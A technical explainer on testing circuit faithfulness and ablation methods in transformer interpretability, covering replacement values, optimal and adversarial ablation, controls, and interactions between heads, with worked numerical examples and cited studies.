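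Freezing the scales didn't always make circuits more faithful. It improved the circuits' performance on same-gender sentences in a model with a stream of 3,072 dimensions, but worsened it in a model with 1,024. Drori chose the search settings once for each model and task, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected all 100 runs. Freezing is worth doing, but it rules out only one kind of false success.

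### What the results say about sparse models

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but doesn't claim to have shown anything wrong with sparse training itself. A better pruning method might find faithful circuits in the same models. Researchers would then need to check again whether sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones.

Replacing removed nodes with zero may have contributed to the problem. Drori suspects in hindsight that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, although the circuits pruned with averages had around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she". A commenter on the study was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because their own group had generally found the opposite. It is therefore uncertain how far Drori's results apply to circuits pruned with averages, such as those of Gao and colleagues.

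Another commenter questioned the argument from random networks. They said that a search through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but you can still infer what a screw is for from its shape. They linked this to the lottery ticket hypothesis that a large untrained network contains small networks that would do well if trained alone. Someone replied that the networks in the cited work were never trained, even after selection, and the commenter accepted the correction. The screw comparison is still partly right, because a search can find a real mechanism as well as a false one, though you can't tell which from the search result alone.

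Gao and colleagues' removal test shows that the full model depends on the nodes in their circuits, but those nodes could still do something different in the full model than in the isolated circuit, as in the table above.

### How the 87% score depends on the method

A circuit found by hand can also have a misleading score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the 26-head circuit for indirect object identification, which kept 87% of the logit difference in the original test. They varied choices that might seem like technical details.

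| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove connections outside the circuit instead of heads | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Replace heads with their output on another prompt instead of an average | Falls |
| Compute the average from more prompts | Rises |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first, or only those in which it comes second | Differs between the two |
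| Average the percentages of single prompts | Rises |

The change from heads to connections matters most, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections. When they removed whole heads, every connection between the remaining heads stayed in place, including some that weren't part of their circuit. For example, the heads that attend to the previous token could still send information directly to the name movers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that components can use connections that the discovery method never identified.

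A score of 150% is no better than 100%, because it means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. The circuit is therefore missing something that normally weakens this preference.

The number of prompts in the average matters because a small sample gives a noisy average. Miller and colleagues needed only about four prompts to reproduce the 87%, and the score kept rising as they added more. They suggest that a noisy average pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while a less noisy one only removes the information about names.

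### Two ways to average over prompts

Suppose there are two prompts. The full model's logit differences are 1 and 4, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. One way to score the circuit is to average first and then divide:

$$\frac{(3 + 2)/2}{(1 + 4)/2} = \frac{2.5}{2.5} = 100\%$$

The other way is to divide first and then average:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{1} + \frac{2}{4}\right) = \frac{300\% + 50\%}{2} = 175\%$$

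The circuit is wrong on both prompts, by a factor of three on one and two on the other. The ratio of averages gives a perfect score because the errors cancel. They don't cancel in this way in the average of ratios, but prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name can dominate that average, because their denominators are close to zero.

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues found that scores on single prompts varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. It's best to report the spread over prompts alongside either average.

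### Matching the ablation to the question

Miller and colleagues also studied Tracr models, tiny transformers whose correct circuit is known because a compiler produces their weights from a short program. One of these models outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. Its second attention layer receives a connection from the input and uses it only to get each character's position.

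Whether this connection belongs in the circuit depends on how we ablate it. Positions are the same in every text, so replacing the connection's value with its value on another text changes nothing, and a search can leave the connection out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero removes the position information, and the model fails.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model and another Tracr model to test three search methods. The methods replaced values with ones from other texts, but the researchers graded the results against the circuits needed when values are replaced with zero. Two of the methods searched for components, although the correct answers were sets of connections. None of the three fully recovered the expected circuits. When Miller and colleagues corrected both mismatches, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

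For the sentence about Mary and John, zero ablation is the right choice if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all. An average over similar sentences is better if the question is only how the model picks the right name. Researchers should state which question they are studying, because a faithfulness score has no clear meaning without it.

A suitable ablation still doesn't guarantee that the better of two circuits will get the better score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit on how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on separate prompts. Among circuits that four search methods had found in trained language models, the circuit with the better score matched the full model's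 answers less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Both measurements replaced removed signals with their values on other prompts.

The disagreement can be much greater when the ablations differ. For a task in which the model has to predict a year later than the one given, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping parts of a known circuit for others. Scores based on zero ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, and that circuit matched the model's answers less often than the better one, by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

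Given these figures, a small difference in faithfulness is a poor reason to prefer one circuit to another. The figures don't directly show which circuit is closer to the real mechanism, because the second measurement also runs the circuit with replaced signals, and a circuit can give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

### Comparing activations inside and outside the isolated part

The most direct check is to run both the full model and the isolated part on each input, recording the activation of every kept component and, for attention heads, the attention weights. Each component should respond to the same things in both runs, though its activations needn't be identical. For example, if a component distinguishes male names from female names in the isolated part, it should do so in the full model too. All three nodes in the table above fail this check, and so does the head with even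 attention.

When the activations differ, restoring some of the signals from the full model can test whether the changed inputs are responsible. Geng and colleagues restored selected signals in 100 cases where the faithfulness score persistently ranked the worse circuit above the better one, and this reversed the ranking in 96 of them. They had picked the cases, so 96% isn't an estimate of how often this would work in general, but the result is good evidence that changed inputs contribute to the problem.

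It is harder to check whether the isolated part leaves out something important. Drori ranked the nodes of the full model by how much removing each one hurt the task, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit contained few of them, but many of the missing nodes were active on most tokens with no clear pattern. These nodes may only keep the inputs to later layers within their usual range, in which case a circuit could reasonably replace them with a constant. Drori therefore didn't treat the low counts as proof that the circuits were wrong.

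### Testing on inputs the search never used

Testing a circuit on new prompts of the same kind can show whether it depends on chance features of the original sample. One input is far too few because, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains, a circuit may match the model's output on that input while computing a completely different function.

New prompts of the same kind wouldn't have revealed that the pronoun rule was wrong, because both rules give the same answer whenever the genders differ. Revealing it requires shifted inputs, which differ from the search data in a way that separates the possible mechanisms. One can design them by listing the simple rules that would work on the search data and writing prompts on which those rules give different answers. The comparison is informative only if the full model performs well on these prompts, or at least behaves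 distinctively.

A low score on shifted inputs may also have a cause other than the circuit's failure to generalise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found on one version of the indirect object task on other versions. In GPT-2, a circuit found on sentences about two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people, where higher is better. The circuit found on the three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85. A circuit's score on shifted inputs should therefore always be compared with the score of a circuit found on those inputs.

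Existing prompts that the full model gets wrong are useful test inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checked whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. The 26-head circuit scored 0.956 on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model. It gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The circuit therefore explains how the model can get the right answer, but not why it sometimes fails. Because the model rarely makes mistakes on this task, this difference has little effect on an average over all prompts.

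Repeating the search from different starting points, as Oskin did, can produce several circuits that pass the same test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures how similar two circuits are by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. If two circuits share few connections, running both on shifted inputs may show which behaves more like the full model, as it did with the two pronoun rules.

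### Controls for the search itself

A nonsense-task control keeps the model, inputs and search settings the same and changes only the correct answers, replacing them with something the model has no reason to produce. If the nonsense task needs about as many nodes as the real one to reach the same loss, the size and accuracy of the real circuit are no evidence of a learned mechanism. Drori's ratio of 30 to 10 is better than that, but it doesn't show that any particular node in the smaller circuit does what it does in the full model.

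Random parts of equal size are a weaker control. They are worth using to check whether almost any part of that size would work, but a part found by search will nearly always beat a random one because the search has tried far more options. Random parts are more useful for testing an addition to a circuit. Zhang, Geng and colleagues added 63 combinations of a head and a position to the 26-head circuit. On new prompts, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit repeated rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

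An improvement like this could arise just because a larger circuit makes more mistakes of every kind. But random additions of matched size repeated fewer of the model's mistakes than the chosen heads did. Raising the score of the wrong name by a constant, which is a good control for any test with two possible answers, also repeated fewer. The added heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

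### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

An ordinary keep-only test removes everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose two outside components shift the logit difference by +5 and −5. Removing both leaves the difference unchanged, so the circuit passes, but removing only the first lowers it by 5, which may be enough to change the answer. If the circuit contained everything that matters, removing any combination of outside components would have little effect.

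Testing every combination would take too many runs, so an optimiser looks for a bad one. Bushnaq and colleagues do this for the pieces of weight matrices in their parameter decomposition. A commenter on Drori's study recommended the same approach for nodes, and argued that it also makes freezing the normalisation scales unnecessary. The steps are:

1. Choose the components to keep, and leave them fully on.
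2. Give every other component a number between 0 and 1, where 0 removes it and 1 leaves it as it is.
3. Run the model with these settings and measure how far its output is from the target, for example by the drop in the probability of the correct token.
4. Compute the gradient, which shows how changing each number would affect this error.
5. Move every number in the direction that increases the error, and set any that leave the range back to 0 or 1.
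6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times, then score the circuit with the final settings.

As a formula, the setting of component $c$ is

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where $g_c$ is 1 for a kept component and 0 for any other, and $r_c$ is the number the optimiser controls. Values of $g_c$ between 0 and 1 allow for components that are only partly needed. The same procedure can run inside the search for a circuit, so that the search has to keep any component whose removal or presence could do damage.

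Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on the sentence "The princess lost her crown", in which their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

| Pieces kept | How the search treated the other pieces | Probability of "her" with the others off | With an adversary choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Removed them all | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | Let an adversary choose | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two simple paths. One carries the information that the princess is female, and the other detects that the verb "lost" is likely to come before a pronoun. The six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost", but they can't suppress the other pieces that favour different words. The circuit scored higher than the full model's 0.586, which was already a sign that something was missing. Random removal during the search didn't fix this, as it produced a 14-piece circuit whose score also fell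 below 0.0005 against an adversary.

A second example shows that the adversarial test agrees better with ablation in the full model. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention pieces in the second layer from the full model lowered this to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the circuit, with everything outside it off, left the probability near 1, so the ordinary keep-only test would have suggested that these pieces don't matter. When an adversary chose the outside pieces, the probability fell to 0.021.

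### Stopping the adversary from exploiting noise

An adversary that is free to remove any set of components can make a good circuit fail. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant components each add 0.01 or −0.01 to the logit difference at random. Their total is usually around 0.3 or −0.3, which is harmless. But if the adversary removes all the negative ones, the roughly 500 that remain add up to about 5, which is a large effect.

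Requiring the adversary to use the same settings for every prompt in a batch prevents this. The signs of the noise differ from prompt to prompt, so settings that make the noise add up to 5 on one prompt will usually make it add up to only about 0.2 on another. A component that really matters affects many prompts in the same way, so the adversary can still exploit its effect.

A test on a single sentence can't share settings across prompts, so for the sentence about the princess, Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary control only the pieces their decomposition had already marked as relevant to that sentence. They set the other pieces at random. This test is less strict than one in which the adversary controls every piece, and it depends on the decomposition having marked the right ones.

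The result also depends on how long the adversary runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested their whole decomposition with shared settings, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. They don't know how much resistance a faithful explanation should have, but suggest that in practice it should withstand any removal someone is likely to make when studying or editing the model. A circuit that fails after a few steps with shared settings is probably missing something important, while a failure that takes hundreds of steps is harder to interpret.

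## Removing a component while the rest of the model runs

Ablation in context changes one component and leaves everything before it unchanged, so the component receives its normal inputs. The researcher has to choose what later components receive in place of its output. This choice can eliminate a large effect or reverse its sign.

### The procedure

1. Pick the behaviour and a measure of it. A logit difference suits a task with two possible answers, while the KL divergence from the full model's prediction covers the whole vocabulary. Accuracy alone hides any effect too small to change the answer.
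2. Pick the inputs. As with direct logit attribution, they should have different correct answers.
3. Pick the component and the token positions at which to replace its output. Replacing it everywhere merges whatever it does at different positions.
4. Pick the replacement value: zero, the component's average output, its output on another input, or the constant that hurts performance least.
5. Pick the controls, such as random components of the same kind and number, and other tasks.
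6. Run every input with and without the replacement, and report the change on each input as well as the average.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compare all four replacement values. They replace a head's output before it reaches the output matrix, so the replacement can't push the stream in a direction the head never writes to. They average each token position separately but pool the late positions that only long prompts reach, since an average over a single prompt would identify that prompt. They leave the padding token at the start of each text unchanged because its value is the same for every input and heads may attend to it when nothing else gives a strong signal.

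### One head and three replacement values

Suppose the correct answer to a prompt is "Mary", and we measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In the full model this difference is 4. One head contributes 3 and everything else contributes 1.

The prompt is one of a set of twelve, and the numbers are the same for eleven of them. The twelfth is an opposite prompt whose answer is "John", where the head contributes −3 and the rest of the model contributes −1. The head's mean contribution is therefore (11 × 3 − 3)/12 = 2.5. For simplicity, this example assumes that contributions add up and that later components don't react to the change.

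| Replacement | The head now supplies | Logit difference | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | What is left if the head writes nothing? |
| Mean | 2.5 | 3.5 | What is left if the head writes the same thing on every prompt? |
| Resample, from the opposite prompt | −3 | −2 | What happens if the head carries the opposite information? |

The effects are 3, 0.5 and 6, and all three are correct. Zero ablation measures the head's whole contribution, including any part that is the same on every prompt, while mean ablation measures only the part specific to this prompt. That part is small here because most of the prompts have the same answer, so the average output already favours "Mary". With six prompts of each kind, the mean would be 0, and mean ablation would leave 1, as zero ablation does. A mean-ablation result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs went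 into the mean.

Resampling from the opposite prompt changes the model's answer to "John". The effect of 6 is twice the head's contribution, because the replacement removes 3 in favour of "Mary" and adds 3 in favour of "John". This effect measures how far the head can move the answer, which is useful for tracing information but overstates what the model would lose without the head. Resampling from one of the eleven prompts instead would have changed nothing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the replacement values as different doses of one intervention, which is useful for studying self-repair.

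### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. One is deletion, where later components lose information about the input. The other is spoofing, where the replacement supplies false information, so the model treats the input as a different one or behaves in a way it never did in training.

Their example is a classifier that relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the sensible output is 50% for each label. Inserting the component's value from the other input instead makes the classifier assign 100% to the wrong label. This is much worse than the 50% output, and the extra harm is due to spoofing.

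Only deletion reflects the component's importance, so Li and Janson look for the replacement that does the least harm while carrying no information about the current input. **Optimal ablation** replaces the output $z$ with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( p(x) \,\|\, p(x \mid do(z = a)) \big) \right]$$

where $p(x)$ is the full model's output distribution on input $x$. The component's importance is the average divergence that remains at $a^*$. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

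No replacement that doesn't depend on the current input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are both constants. Resampling picks a constant at random, so its average loss can't be lower than the best constant's.

In the worked example, if "Mary" and "John" are the only two tokens, the optimal constant is about 1.53. The average divergence over the twelve prompts is 0.31 nats for resampling from the whole set, 0.24 for zero, 0.13 for the mean and 0.10 for the optimal constant. The mean does worse than the optimal constant because it makes the model fairly confident of "Mary" on the prompt whose answer is "John", and KL divergence penalises confident errors heavily. The optimal constant leaves a logit difference of 2.53 on the other eleven prompts and 0.53 on that one, so the model still answers it wrongly but with less confidence than under the mean.

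Li and Janson tested the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the task about Mary and John. They also tried resampling from a matched prompt, the same sentence with other names.

| Replacement | Average loss per component | Optimal loss as a share of this, median component | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
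| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant causes about one ninth as much loss as zero ablation and one third as much as mean ablation. The extra loss from zero and mean ablation can't be due to lost information, because the optimal constant carries no information about the input either. The methods also rank components' importance differently, and zero ablation's ranking is the furthest from the one that matched prompts give.

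Resampling does badly here partly because the prompts come from different templates. The replacement may come from a position that holds an unrelated word, so it brings in information about the wrong part of a sentence. Matched prompts avoid most of this, but they share nearly all their tokens with the original prompt, so the replacement can still carry useful information about the original. They are also hard to construct for many behaviours, since adding "not", for instance, shifts every later token by one position.

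### Criticism and later tests

Optimal ablation doesn't eliminate spoofing, because if a component always carries strong and exact information, there may be no neutral constant to replace its output with. Li and Janson also acknowledge that training the constants could bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task, though they think this is unlikely for complex tasks.

This risk is greater for whole circuits than for single components, because the search can adjust many constants at once. When 1,000 connections were kept, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than those under matched prompts and 88% lower loss than those under resampling. Li and Janson see this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier tests suggested. Some of the improvement could equally come from the constants, rather than the circuit, producing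 part of the behaviour.

Their better argument for optimal ablation uses circuits that people had found by hand. On the task about Mary and John, a search using the other replacement methods could find smaller circuits with about 85% lower loss than the hand-found circuit, which makes the hand-found circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. This favours optimal ablation if we trust the careful manual work.

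A later benchmark, *MIB* (2025), was less favourable to optimal constants. It found circuits by estimating each connection's effect under three kinds of replacement. For GPT-2 on the same task, the distance between circuit and model was 0.03 with matched prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants, where 0 is best. But the benchmark also used matched prompts to score the circuits, which favours circuits found that way. To save computation, it trained the constants in advance, whereas Li and Janson had trained them together with the circuit.

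*MIB* also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so the score there measures how well each method identifies the right connections. The order was different on this model, with means scoring 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and matched prompts 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Optimal constants did no better than means in either test, and *MIB* reports that they take too long to train on larger models.

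Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed a constant that takes less compute to find, the most common value of each coordinate of a head's output. They replaced a random half of these coordinates throughout four models. Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the most common values, 49.7% with means, 48.0% with zeros and between 18% and 27% with resampling. The resampled values came from random or generated text, so they were further from the real inputs than values from similar prompts would be.

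The ranking of the constants varied between models, so none is best everywhere. In an image model, the differences between them were not statistically significant. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zeros did better than the most common values once 90% of the coordinates had been removed. For a single component in a small model, optimal ablation gives the best estimate of what the model would lose. In other cases, using both mean ablation and matched prompts is reasonable, because they measure different things and a large difference between their results is informative.

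### A head that mattered only under zero ablation

A hobbyist posted an example of such a disagreement in 2026. They had trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find which head activates it, they removed the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences of the form "A B … A".

| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
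|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggested that head 3 drives the feature, and the researchers had half drafted a write-up saying so before mean ablation contradicted it. Their explanation is that the head never outputs exactly zero in training, so the model's response to a zero is unpredictable, whereas the mean is a more normal value.

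A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the model to behave strangely, is that head 3 pushes the feature up by a similar amount on every sequence. Zero ablation would remove this push, while mean ablation would keep it. The average came from the same sequences, all of which contain a repeated word, so it would preserve anything the head does whenever a word repeats.

Mean ablation was also unlikely to show much on this measure. If a feature responds linearly to a head, replacing the head's output with its mean leaves the feature's average activation unchanged, however strongly the head affects it. Similarly, in the worked example, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" averages 3.33 over the twelve prompts both before and after mean ablation, although the model now gets the twelfth prompt wrong. The 7% rise must therefore come from something nonlinear, such as the MLP between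 the head and the feature or the feature's own threshold.

The experiment therefore doesn't show whether head 3 detects repetition. A better test would be to replace the head's output with its average over similar sequences without a repeated word, and see whether the feature's activation falls. The result also comes from one layer of one model, and the hobbyist warns against relying on the exact percentages. Removing head 6 reduced another feature's activation by about 30% under both methods.

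Different ablation methods can also give the same result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that is given sums whose answers are all off by one and continues the pattern. When certain heads were removed, the model always gave the ordinary sum, whether their outputs were replaced with zero, a mean or a value chosen for each prompt. The replacement value is therefore much less likely to be the cause of the effect.

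Circuits can be as sensitive to the choice of replacement values as single heads are. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits found using replacement values from altered prompts. When means replaced those values, the circuits for one programming task scored 0.00 in two models but 0.92 in a third. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs used to find them than on other ranges. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. A researcher who had tried only resampling could have concluded that the model uses specialised circuits for different inputs.

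### One prompt or a whole set

Ablating a component on one prompt shows what it contributed to that prediction. This is the right test for explaining a particular error, but it can't show whether the component usually matters. In the worked example, mean-ablating the head changes the answer on the twelfth prompt, moving the logit difference by 5.5, from −4 to 1.5. On each of the other eleven prompts, the difference moves by only 0.5, so testing just one of those would suggest that the head barely matters.

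Averaging over the set can also mislead, since the average movement of 0.92 doesn't match the movement on any single prompt. If the measure is always "Mary" minus "John", zero ablation lowers it by 3 on eleven prompts and raises it by 3 on the twelfth, so the effects partly cancel. Using the correct name minus the wrong one avoids this, because zero ablation then lowers the measure by 3 on every prompt. A list or histogram of the individual changes shows these patterns, and can reveal a component that matters only on rare inputs if the set contains some.

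How well a task-wide circuit represents individual prompts depends on the size of its components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five language models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used gradients to estimate which 10% of components mattered most, then built a task-wide circuit from the components selected on at least half of the prompts. This circuit typically covered 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt when the components were heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. Removing the shared neurons still damaged performance on most tasks, but this test misses nearly all the neurons selected for any particular prompt.

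### Removing one path or all paths

The removals described so far cut all of a head's paths at once, so they measure its total effect. Path patching can instead remove only the head's direct path to the logits.

Suppose the remaining 1 in the worked example comes from a later head that attends to "Mary" only because of the first head's output. Zeroing only the first head's direct path leaves 1, and zeroing all its paths leaves 0. If the later head instead contributes more after the removal, which is called self-repair, zeroing all the first head's paths leaves more than 1.

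We need the direct test to claim that a head raises the logit of "Mary" by its own output, and the test of all paths to claim that the model depends on the head. Likewise, a claim about any other single connection requires a test of that connection alone. Li and Janson count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, including separate ones into each head's queries, keys and values. Cutting all the connections that leave a component is the same as removing it.

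### Selective attention without an effect

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows why attending to something specific isn't enough reason to pick out a head, though researchers often use it as one. The study examined TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The model has 18 layers, with three heads in each layer's attention across columns. The team gave it rows with three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and the target $y = ab + c$.

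In layer 0, heads 0 and 2 were equally selective, each with a normalised attention entropy of 0.22, where 0 means that all the attention goes to one place and 1 means that it is spread evenly. Removing head 2 shifted the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head in any layer, while removing head 0 had almost no effect. The result for head 2 was stable across test sizes (0.078 with 64 rows and 0.076 with 512). The effect is small in absolute terms, and the paper has no description of what replaced the removed heads' outputs, so it is unclear how much a different replacement would change the effect.

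Gupta and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment. They corrupted the input, inserted one head's output from the uncorrupted run, and measured how much of the original prediction this restored. Among the heads numbered 2 in each layer, removal had the largest effect in layer 0 and restoration had the largest effect in layer 6. They describe this as a difference between the layer where the head is most necessary and the layer where it is most restorable. However, these two heads are separate components that share only a number, so the result doesn't describe one component with two roles.

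The two experiments can give different results even for the same component. Removal takes away everything the head writes, while restoration brings back only the part that the corruption changed. The model could depend heavily on a head that mostly carries information about $a$ and $c$, yet restoring that head after corrupting $b$ would do little.

Redundancy can produce the reverse pattern. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that removing any one of several components can leave the decision unchanged, even though swapping in any one component's value from another input changes it. Suppose two heads each contribute 0.5 to a logit difference of 1. Removing either leaves 0.5, so the answer stays the same. If each contributes −1 on another prompt, swapping in that value for one head gives −0.5 and changes the answer. When a behaviour needs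 two components, removing either breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it.

The TabPFN results also depended on the number of test rows. Restoring a single position brought back the whole prediction when there was one test row, but no single position did so when there were 64. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the computation can't be localised to one position under averaging, but the average covers 64 predictions, and one position may affect only one of them.

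### What a positive result supports

If removing a head lowers the logit difference far more than removing random heads does, and this holds for several replacement values, we can claim that the model's output on these inputs depends on what the head writes at the chosen positions. The size of the drop applies only to the replacement used. The result doesn't show what information the head carries, or whether the head computed it or only passed it on from an earlier component.

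The random control matters because removing enough of anything hurts a model. Li and Subramani build it into their measure:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random components} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

A control removes random components that match the circuit's in number and type. *Circuit Condensation* trains models to concentrate a behaviour in few connections. Cutting the connections in one of its circuits reduced accuracy on the Mary and John task to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. Only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut alone, so finding no effect from cutting a single connection would have been misleading.

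A small effect is also weak evidence if the removal was incomplete, as it often is when the component is a direction found by a probe. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed such directions and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was as accurate as the original in every case, because other directions contained the same information. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly and compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. This showed that representations that had seemed irrelevant account for most of the task performance. A large effect from removing one direction is ambiguous too, since the information the researcher meant to remove is still there.

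### Transistors and video games

A component can also be necessary for a behaviour without being specialised for it. The best-known demonstration is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods led to the right explanation.

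The simulated chip has 3,510 transistors and ran three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, so one might call them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

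That description would be wrong, because the transistors implement simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and no part of the chip is dedicated to Donkey Kong. A transistor can be necessary for just one of the three games because the other two don't use the operation it helps implement, or don't need it to start. With a different set of games, the same transistor might look necessary for several or for none.

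The experiment had perfect access to the system and no measurement noise, so more data would not have helped. But its measure was crude, recording only whether a game started, which depends on a huge number of operations. A logit difference on carefully chosen prompts can isolate a much smaller set of operations. Jonas and Kording suggest that removals would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation, such as the same calculation at every step. This is fairly easy to arrange in language models, because one can write prompts that differ only in a name. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to the study by calling for a formal definition of reverse engineering a circuit, because it is hard to judge any method's success without one.

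### Controls on other tasks

One response is to test the component on other tasks too. Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and compared the damage to that task with the average damage from removing the other five tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. These circuits had passed the necessity test on most tasks, but they consisted largely of parts necessary for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. At least one of those heads also had a general role, since it mostly attended to the start of the text.

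For circuits of neurons the difference was 29.4 points, so smaller components can be much more specific. The neuron circuit for the task about Mary and John was an exception, because removing it didn't affect that task at all. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for these tests and reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

This control identifies components that are necessary for everything, like the 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped all the games. It wouldn't have caught the supposed Donkey Kong transistors, which pass it if the other tasks are Space Invaders and Pitfall.

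Finding a second component that shows the opposite pattern doesn't solve this. Psychologists call it a double dissociation when one kind of damage impairs task A but not task B, and another impairs B but not A. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. Damage to the small parts that differ would still produce a double dissociation.

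The choice of control tasks therefore matters more than their number. Suppose a head seems to be specialised for completing the sentence about Mary and John, but might just copy names. A good control would be another task that requires copying a name, such as repeating the last name in a list. If removing the head hurts that task too, the head probably performs a more general operation that both tasks use. Arithmetic and trivia questions would be poor controls because neither requires copying a name.

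## Backups and opposing components that distort ablation results

Removing components one at a time gives one number per component. Adding these numbers up or ranking the components by them works only if each component contributes the same amount whatever else is running. The numbers are too small for components that can replace each other, and too large for components that depend on each other.

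### Two heads joined by OR or AND

Suppose a behaviour depends on two heads, A and B, and scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. The heads could combine by OR, where either head is enough, by AND, where the behaviour needs both, or by addition, where each head supplies half of the score.

| How the heads combine | Loss without A | Loss without B | Sum of the two | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
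| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Addition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Removing one head at a time misses the effect of the OR pair and counts the effect of the AND pair twice. The interaction is the loss from removing both heads minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. It is +1 for OR, −1 for AND and 0 for addition. With three heads joined by OR, removing any two also causes no loss, because the third is enough.

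Restoring one head at a time gives the opposite pattern, with a large effect for OR and none for AND, so running both tests distinguishes the two cases.

Two components can look like an OR even if no component reacts to the removal of another. If two heads each contribute 0.8 to a logit difference of 1, removing either leaves 0.2 and the model still answers correctly, while removing both leaves −0.6 and it answers incorrectly. The heads look like an OR when only accuracy is measured, although their effects on the logit difference add exactly.

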